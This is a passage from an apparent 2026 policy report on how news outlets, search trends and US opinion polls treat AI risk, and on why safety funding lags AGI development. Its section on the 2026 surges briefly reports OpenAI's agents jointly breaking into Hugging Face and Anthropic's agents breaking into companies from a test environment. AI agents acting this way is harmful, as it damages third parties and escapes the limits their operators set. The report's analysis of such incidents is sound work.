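| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the AI articles in the sample. Outlets on the political right covered it more than those on the left (9.1% versus 6.8%). These figures are approximate because they rely on labels from GPT-4o, which put 14.6% of harms in an irrelevant category when the researchers compared its labels with their own on 1,060 harms.

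A broader definition of safety gives a much higher figure. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries and uses a safety category that includes both dangerous abilities and ordinary failures. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Left-wing outlets tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control.

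Neither study has a separate category for AGI. The 40 search terms in *Towards Leveraging News Media* include "General Artificial Intelligence" but not "Artificial General Intelligence" or "AGI". *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, counted a warning that AGI was close as an example of long-term risk. The existential-risk share is a poor substitute for an AGI figure, because articles about AGI can also be about business plans or forecasts, and articles about extinction may not mention AGI.

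### What a Google Trends figure means

Google does not publish its raw search logs, as *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026) notes, so outsiders have to rely on the 0-to-100 index in Google Trends, which Google calculates like this:

index = 100 × (term's share of searches that month ÷ its highest share in the period)

A new peak therefore lowers every earlier number. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

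| Month | Searches for the term, per million searches | Index in a chart ending in 2023 | Index in a chart ending in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| May 2023 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| September 2026 | 100 | Not included | 100 |

The search index sets each term's peak to 100. If a new peak is five times as high, the index for May 2023 falls from 100 to 20, although the same number of people searched that month. Two terms downloaded separately can't be compared, since each is scaled to its own peak. A chart of "AI safety" could look as high as a chart of "ChatGPT" even if "AI safety" had a tiny fraction of the searches.

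*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) puts monthly US search figures for 20 AI-related terms on a common scale and extracts the pattern that best explains how they changed. This pattern accounts for 58.8% of the variation and seems to reflect general interest in AI. A second pattern, which accounts for 13.1%, separates the later surge of interest in generative AI and its regulation from earlier searches.

The researchers checked the general index against a survey question about how much people had heard about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57 across only three dates. With so few points, two unrelated series would show a correlation at least that strong about 60% of the time, so this is hardly any evidence that the index measures public awareness.

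### The surges of 2022 and 2023

Researchers often identify surges in attention by looking for months when it is well above its underlying trend. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026), which did not cover AI, used this rule on nine topics and found 48 peaks in news articles and 40 in Google searches. News and search interest are therefore related but not interchangeable. The rule works less well for lasting changes, because a new level of coverage eventually becomes part of the trend.

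OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In Sweden, the number of articles about AI rose sharply from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks only modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. Interest lasted at least a year. The article about ChatGPT was the most viewed on English Wikipedia in 2023, with more than 49 million views, according to the Wikimedia Foundation.

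Two public statements then drew attention to catastrophic risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of leading American AI companies (AFP, *Doomsday tech*, 2026).

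By late June the editors of *Nature* were objecting to how much attention the subject received. A week after their editorial, *The Washington Post* published a sceptical article about students' interest in an AI apocalypse. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, notes that extinction had meanwhile come up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament. Political interest continued until at least the Bletchley Park summit in November, about seven months after the open letter. But the subject never dominated reporting, since the 7.2% share found by Allaham and colleagues covers this whole period.

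### The surges of 2026

The July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents stayed in the news for about a month because details kept emerging. On 18 August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new information about how the agents had worked together before the attack. Members of Congress were demanding an urgent investigation. Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from an internal test environment, which made it harder to treat the Hugging Face intrusion as one developer's mistake.

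The second surge began in the second week of September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. By 10 September his post had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read it will be much lower.

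Coxon's post was one of several causes. OpenAI had published several blog posts expressing worry the weekend before, and the heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, thought had increased the attention further. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, as Charles (2026) reported in *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job*. Monthly data would combine these events into one peak, so they could not be used to measure how much each contributed.

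The story soon spread beyond the technology press. On 28 September CNN published an article about parents who feared that AI would end humanity before their children grew up (Shammas, 2026, *Parents confront a new fear*). *AISN #82* reported that AI was also a major topic at the United Nations and during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Fortune published commentary on the extinction warnings as late as 9 October, so the surge in coverage lasted at least a month.

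### Who shapes the coverage

AI companies influence news coverage most regularly because they release the products and know most about them. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, wrote in its article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024) that industry sources tend to lead coverage and that journalists often accept their claims about what AI can do. He cited a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage had grown strongly and was largely positive and economic in focus.

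Other research suggests that reporters are more critical than this. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found plenty of tension and doubt about AI's future, but also a habit of treating the technology's advance as inevitable. The two findings are compatible if journalists question companies' behavior but accept their account of where AI is heading.

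Researchers have influence when they publicly disagree with their employers, as Coxon and Chughtai did. Their inside knowledge makes their claims newsworthy, but it may also make those claims hard for reporters to check. Their statements can reach a huge audience before news outlets decide how to cover them.

Campaign groups can time their statements around news events. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the company's initial public offering. The offering raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center's own newsletter. The statement gave reporters a critical angle on a business story they were already going to cover.

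Broader debates also affect how journalists present these events. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identified three main debates, including whether to slow or speed up AI development. They also cite a study of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI, so this worry was in the news well before ChatGPT.

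### Money for AI journalism

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, pledged to spend $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Its first two grants, which together account for 7% of the pledge, were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video show by the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a reporting team at NPR, the American public radio network.

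The Tarbell Center's priorities include investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying, AI in China, effects on jobs, and AI's potential benefits, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). Over the previous four years, the centre had committed only about $400,000 in grants of $1,000 to $20,000, mostly to early-career journalists and individual projects. The new grants will usually be $50,000 to $500,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

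The centre also places journalists in newsrooms for nine months. Past hosts include CBS News and *TIME*, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $26.0 million in grants to the centre from 2022 to 2026, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. Most of the $10 million may therefore already be counted in totals for AI safety giving.

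AI companies also fund journalism. In September 2026, OpenAI gave another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit, for its fellowship programme for local newsrooms. Half was cash and half was credit for OpenAI's products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The credits could make the newsrooms more dependent on a company they also cover.

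### The charge that donors manufacture fear

During the September surge, others repeated David Sacks's charge, based on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research, that distrust of AI was manufactured. On the conservative site Hot Air, Welborn (2026) asked *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*

Some critics of the coverage blame the AI industry instead. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that technology companies had persuaded the press to publish "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that a warning about a product's terrible power also advertises that power. Newton accepted that companies are flawed messengers who might be marketing, shifting blame or seeking favourable regulation, but thought their warnings should be taken seriously. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.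 The next month, his show became Tarbell's first large grantee.

Coefficient Giving disputed Weiss-Blatt's account. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says the centre keeps donors out of its work and stays out of the editorial decisions of the newsrooms it funds. The centre names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said the centre had not interfered when it worked with Newton's publication, Platformer.

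These rules protect individual stories better than they protect the choice of subjects. A newsroom that wants a grant, whether from OpenAI or another funder, has reason to propose a subject on the funder's list, so the overall mix of coverage can change without anyone interfering.

The evidence fits limited donor influence better than a manufactured panic. Each of the four surges followed a product release, a public statement, a security incident or a resignation, and Tarbell announced its large grants only after the last surge. Tarbell was already receiving money in 2022, yet existential risk made up a small part of coverage through 2024. Donors may still have made newsrooms more willing to report such events. A better test would compare how coverage changed at outlets after they hosted a Tarbell fellow with how it changed at similar outlets that never hosted one.

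### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already causes. The 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) made a similar case about data centres and AI weapons.

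Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines each group read would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

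Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
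| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these numbers is negative, though all of them should be if extinction headlines distracted people. That drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points in the impact rating. In the table, only the increase of 0.18 was significant after the correction. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

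The experiments measured concern just after people had read a few headlines. Concern isn't limited in the way that time is, so someone can rate both dangers highly and still read only about extinction. The participants came from Prolific, a paid survey website, and the samples were balanced for politics and gender but not fully representative. The participants answered in 2024, when the subject was much less prominent than in September 2026.

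Editors, funders and legislators face a harder choice, because a page, a grant or a hearing used for one subject can't be used for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle its effects on funding and regulation.

Article counts offer some evidence about whether editors let existential risk crowd out other AI harms. In Sweden, coverage of short-term risks grew faster than coverage of long-term ones after ChatGPT's release, the opposite of what crowding out would produce. In the 27-country sample, articles about societal harms outnumbered those about existential risk by seven to one. Environmental harm, however, received only about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. This gives Lennard's complaint some support, though environmental harm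 might have received just as little coverage if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased investment in AI, and that this investment then made people worry more about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, critics would still have to show that the extra money reduced efforts to address present harms.

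## What opinion polls show about public concern

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but very few say it should be Congress's top priority. Concern about AI is separate from its salience, which is how high people rank it among their priorities. Polls also measure awareness, which is how much people have heard about AI.

### Awareness

Nearly all adults in the United States have heard of AI. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults, "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" Of these, 45% answered "a great deal" or "a lot", 34% "a moderate amount" and 18% "a little", while 4% said they had heard nothing.

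In a March 2026 poll, 45% of adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), compared with 47% when Quinnipiac asked the same question in April 2025. Another year of news coverage made no clear difference to how well people felt they understood AI. Both polls rely on self-ratings, and neither question measured whether people had heard of AGI or safety research.

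### Concern

The longest consistent series on concern comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel mainly concerned, mainly excited, or both equally. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these results.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
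|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became popular. Changes since then are too small to mean much. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Interviews ended on 28 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion and the September resignations, so the series cannot yet show whether those events raised concern.

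Other questions show that opinion of AI worsened over the past year. In 2026, nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved in the two years before that and young adults account for much of the reversal. Quinnipiac found a larger rise. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

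These increases are compatible with Pew's flat trend, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now very worried would give Pew the same answer both times.

Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many other countries, according to Faverio and Kikuchi's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares the United States with 24 others. In 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The median across all 25 countries in Pew's survey was 34%, and the figure for South Korea was 16%, so American polls are a poor guide to what voters elsewhere want.

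### The pace of development

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, during the surge in news about extinction warnings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

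*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of adults said in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Some of them would probably have said "too quickly" or "about right" if pressed, so comparing that poll with the September one can't show whether opinion moved after the surge.

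Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on the pace of AI development. An AP-NORC poll found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). At the start of June, YouGov (2026) had found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans giving that answer to a similar question. President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown in September, which could have changed some Republicans' minds, but the two polls also differed in wording and sample.

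### What people worry about

Public concern about AI extends well beyond fear of a catastrophe. Voters in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, a student-run survey, worried most about misinformation and about people thinking less for themselves. Annenberg found that 41% of employed adults were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried mainly about job losses, and he also mentioned the killer robots in the film *The Terminator*.

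About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Respondents may have been thinking of the loss of control that AI safety researchers study, or of more ordinary matters such as who decides eligibility for government benefits. In the Yale poll, 79% wanted humans to do all or most of that work. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, and respondents did not have to choose between the two.

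### AI as an election issue

Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) provides one of the clearest measures of how low AI ranks among voters' concerns. The survey company Verasight interviewed 3,429 registered voters from 9 to 23 March 2026. They saw pairs of issues from a list of 30 and chose the one in each pair that mattered more to their vote. Voters of all ages chose AI 24% of the time, which put it third from the bottom, and the cost of living 84% of the time.

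The 24% is the share of comparisons with other issues that AI won, not the share of voters who consider AI important. If every issue mattered equally to voters, each would win half of its comparisons.

Later polls used other methods. The *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts to name one top priority for Congress. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on an October AP-NORC poll that let 1,119 adults name several issues as among the most important to their vote.

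| Poll, 2026 | What the figures measure | AI | Another issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, March | How often voters preferred the issue in a pair | 24% | Cost of living, 84% |
| Navigator, May | Voters who named it as the one top priority for Congress | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| AP-NORC, October | Adults who named it among the most important issues | 35% | Economy, 85% |

These three results come from different questions, so the difference between 1% in May and 35% in October is not evidence that salience rose. The same voter could name prices as the top concern, choose AI over a foreign policy issue when offered the pair, and include AI in a long list of important subjects. No pollster appears to have asked the same question in the spring and again just before the midterm elections of 3 November, so any rise cannot be measured.

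AI still ranked low in AP-NORC's October poll, well behind health care (69%) and the war in Iran (64%). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

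Voters were more interested in AI when asked about Congress's work. In *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. The same share wanted it to investigate the Trump administration, and about eight in ten wanted it to prioritise lowering the cost of living.

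Data centres were a clearer campaign issue. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. But much of this concern is about electricity. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. A candidate could satisfy these voters by keeping their electricity bills down, without spending anything on AI safety.

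In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff named AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

### How wording changes the answer

Two polls from the last week of September 2026 asked which party would handle AI better. AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party or both equally. Quinnipiac asked registered voters to choose between the parties and recorded "no difference" only when someone volunteered it (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

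| Answer | AP-NORC | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 23% | 42% |
| Republican Party | 21% | 29% |
| Neither, or no difference | 39% | 13% |
| Both equally | Nearly 20% | Not offered |
| No opinion | Not reported | 16% |

The Democrats led by 13 points in one poll and by 2 points, within the margin of error, in the other. AP-NORC interviewed adults and Quinnipiac's figures are for registered voters, but that difference is unlikely to explain why the share choosing a party fell from 71% to 44%. Many people evidently lean towards a party on AI when pressed, but have no real confidence in it. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll earlier that month even gave the Republicans a small lead.

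Offering a neutral answer can also make the public look less hostile. In September, Quinnipiac found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. In Annenberg's poll earlier in the year, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Opposition may have grown between the polls, but the identical level of support suggests that many of the people who told Quinnipiac they were opposed would have chosen a neutral answer if offered one.

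### Regulation and slowing down

Large majorities support safety rules in nearly every poll that asks about them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults. Of these, 89% wanted companies to disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system.

Fewer people want to stop AI development than want safety standards for it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

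The way the options were described probably helped the standards win. The option for standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option for no regulation put all the responsibility on users. A supporter of light regulation might have written that companies would remain liable for harm their products cause. The institute paired each option with the strongest objection to it and publishes its full question wording, so readers can judge this themselves. It recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. AP-NORC instead invites a random sample of households, which gives its margin of error a firmer basis.

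In April 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules, circulated a memo of AI polls that supported its position. In one, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large", wording that gives respondents a reason to agree (Public Citizen, 2026). The memo also lists a 2023 finding that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and a 2026 finding that 66% of Americans thought development needed to slow. Different pollsters asked different groups, so the lower figure is not evidence that support for slowing AI fell.

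Polls by news organisations can mislead in the same way. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters told Fox News they favoured careful AI development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A month later, Fox News asked about the pace of AI use and offered three possible answers; six in ten said it was too fast and three in ten said it was about right. Many people who favour care therefore seem content with the present speed, so the 80% figure does not measure support for a slowdown.

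### Accepting a cost

The most common trade-off in AI polls is between safety and speed. In Quinnipiac's September survey of 1,202 adults, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans wanted the United States to advance in AI but also to keep rules for safety and data security. Gallup did that research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who has invested in AI companies and funds safety research.

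Most respondents can easily accept a delay, since AI companies would bear most of the visible burden. Politico's poll tested support when respondents would have to pay more themselves, although for data centres rather than safety. 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

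Pollsters rarely ask about public money for AI safety. The Economist/YouGov (2026) survey of 1,381 registered voters, conducted on 2–5 October, included questions about government spending on defence, veterans, education, the environment and foreign aid, but not on AI. Support for a safety law is a poor measure of support for public funding, because a law can make companies pay for tests at very little cost to the government.

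A more useful poll would give randomly chosen groups of respondents different budgets for the American testing centre, CAISSI, and say where the money would come from. It could test the House bill's $20 million a year (about 6 cents per American), the $100 million that Jay Obernolte proposed (about 29 cents), and $1 billion (about $3). If support were equally high for all three, respondents would be approving of testing in general rather than a particular budget. If it fell sharply at $1 billion, legislators would have some evidence of how much spending the public would accept.

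### What polls can tell a legislator

A legislator who votes for safety testing can be fairly confident that most constituents will not object. Support for testing crosses party lines and appears in random samples as well as in campaign groups' polls. In a Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but they did not say whether they would give up a candidate they liked on health care or prices. AI's low rankings in the Yale and AP-NORC polls suggest that most would not.

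The Counterfactual, a newsletter on AI policy, goes further and argues that public support "changes nothing" until people care enough to vote on it or call their representatives. It proposes spending billions of dollars on media and political campaigns to turn general approval into pressure. The House science committee's unanimous vote for the CAISSI bill in June 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since AI was hardly anyone's top issue at the time. But the committee only authorised the money. The low priority voters give AI may matter more when Congress decides what to spend, because CAISSI then has to compete with programmes whose supporters will notice a cut.

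A legislator also can't learn from polls whether $20 million or $1 billion is the right amount. That depends on what the testing centre could do with the money and how much harm it would prevent, which the public has little way of knowing. Polls are more useful on questions about values, such as how much delay people would accept in return for safer AI.

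## Explanations for the shortfall, and the case that there is none

By every measure, building AGI receives many times as much money as making AI safe. Many economists attribute gaps like this to incentives, while some psychologists and safety researchers attribute them to how people judge unfamiliar dangers. Others deny that safety is short of money.

### Safety as a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Governments face the same problem, since other countries share the benefits of the measures each one pays for.

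Suppose ten equal countries share a danger, and each $1 spent on safety saves them $5 in total. Each country receives a tenth of the benefit, so a country gets back only $0.50 for every $1 it spends.

| Countries that spend $1 | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| None | No payers | $0 |
| One | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Nine | +$3.50 | +$4.50 |
| All ten | +$4.00 | No non-payers |

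All ten countries do well if everyone pays, but each can gain another $0.50 by refusing to pay, whatever the others do. A binding agreement would solve the problem, and it would not need to include all ten. If three countries each paid $1, each would get back $1.50.

Spending would probably not fall to zero without an agreement, because the best projects do much more good per dollar than the average one. A country acting alone would pay for any project that saves the world more than $10 per dollar spent, since its own tenth of the savings would exceed the cost. It would skip projects that save between $1 and $10 per dollar, even though the world would gain from them.

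Large countries have more reason to pay. A country that received 30% of the benefit would get back $1.50 for each dollar it spent, so it would profit from paying alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may belong to what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do.

The United States should be in that group. On the simple version of Jones's model, it would gain from spending tens of billions of dollars a year even if it counted only American lives. Yet Britain, with a much smaller economy, plans to spend about eight times as much on its AI Security Institute as the United States allocates to CAISI. If free-riding between countries were the main cause of low government spending, the United States would be spending more than Britain.

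The theory fits companies better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that basic research has large upfront costs and produces knowledge that others can use, which is the usual argument for public grants. A company that discovers how to detect deception in its models pays for all the failed attempts, while its rivals can learn the method from the published paper.

The problem is worse when the benefits go to future generations. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, observes that even a world government might count only a small part of the benefit of preventing extinction, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay. The theory also helps explain why philanthropists supply more than half of the estimated safety funding for 2026. A donor who cares about everyone counts the full $5 in the example above.

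### Competition

Gan notes that Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company that moves many chips to safety research therefore loses sales or delays training its next model, and a rival may overtake it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically, with *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who succeeds to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

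Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. The table below gives the probability of disaster, 1 − *s*, when µ is 1.

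| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 0% |
| Five | 80% | 60% |

More information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which information about rivals can make the race more or less dangerous. Teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they discover they are close.

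*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that adding firms moves an industry's resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

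Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives illustrative numbers for the effect. It uses the same 18-month scenario as his model of how a company divides its computing, but with three competing labs. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing to safety, while leaving them free to race, would cut it only to 53.6%.

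Gan attributes most of the difference to competition for commercial leadership, but this result partly follows from an assumption. He set the strength of competition to whatever value would make the labs race at the chosen speed. If overconfidence also makes companies hurry, his method would count its effect as competition. His model also holds the labs' safety spending fixed, so it explains their speed better than their safety budgets.

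Competition does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever AI capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, but racing is not a stable outcome if the danger is high, because each firm has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are possible. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival responds.

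Some writers doubt the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, given the added risks and the chance of provoking its opponents to race too. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly writes that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that AI may pose an assurance problem, in which each side would prefer to slow down if it were confident that the others would too. Inspections might then be enough to get them to slow down, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties.

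Experiments offer some evidence that people respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to match their rival's choice in the previous round, while the level of risk had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect. But players in an experiment have much less at stake than an AI company, and they don't have to answer to a regulator or the public.

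Companies' behaviour in 2026 fits an assurance problem fairly well. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh recount that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing development. Six companies signed a White House accord that month, but it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Yet OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer without waiting for its rivals, so competition leaves companies some room to act alone.

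### Doubt and stigma

For years AGI was a disreputable subject, and the people who worried about it had a poor reputation too. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that about ten years ago people found the organization's interest in AI safety "really weird". Even researchers who studied competition over AI distanced themselves from AGI. *To regulate or not* (2019), which modeled a race for AI supremacy, described the public's idea of AGI as "Hollywood-like" and a source of "unnecessary fears".

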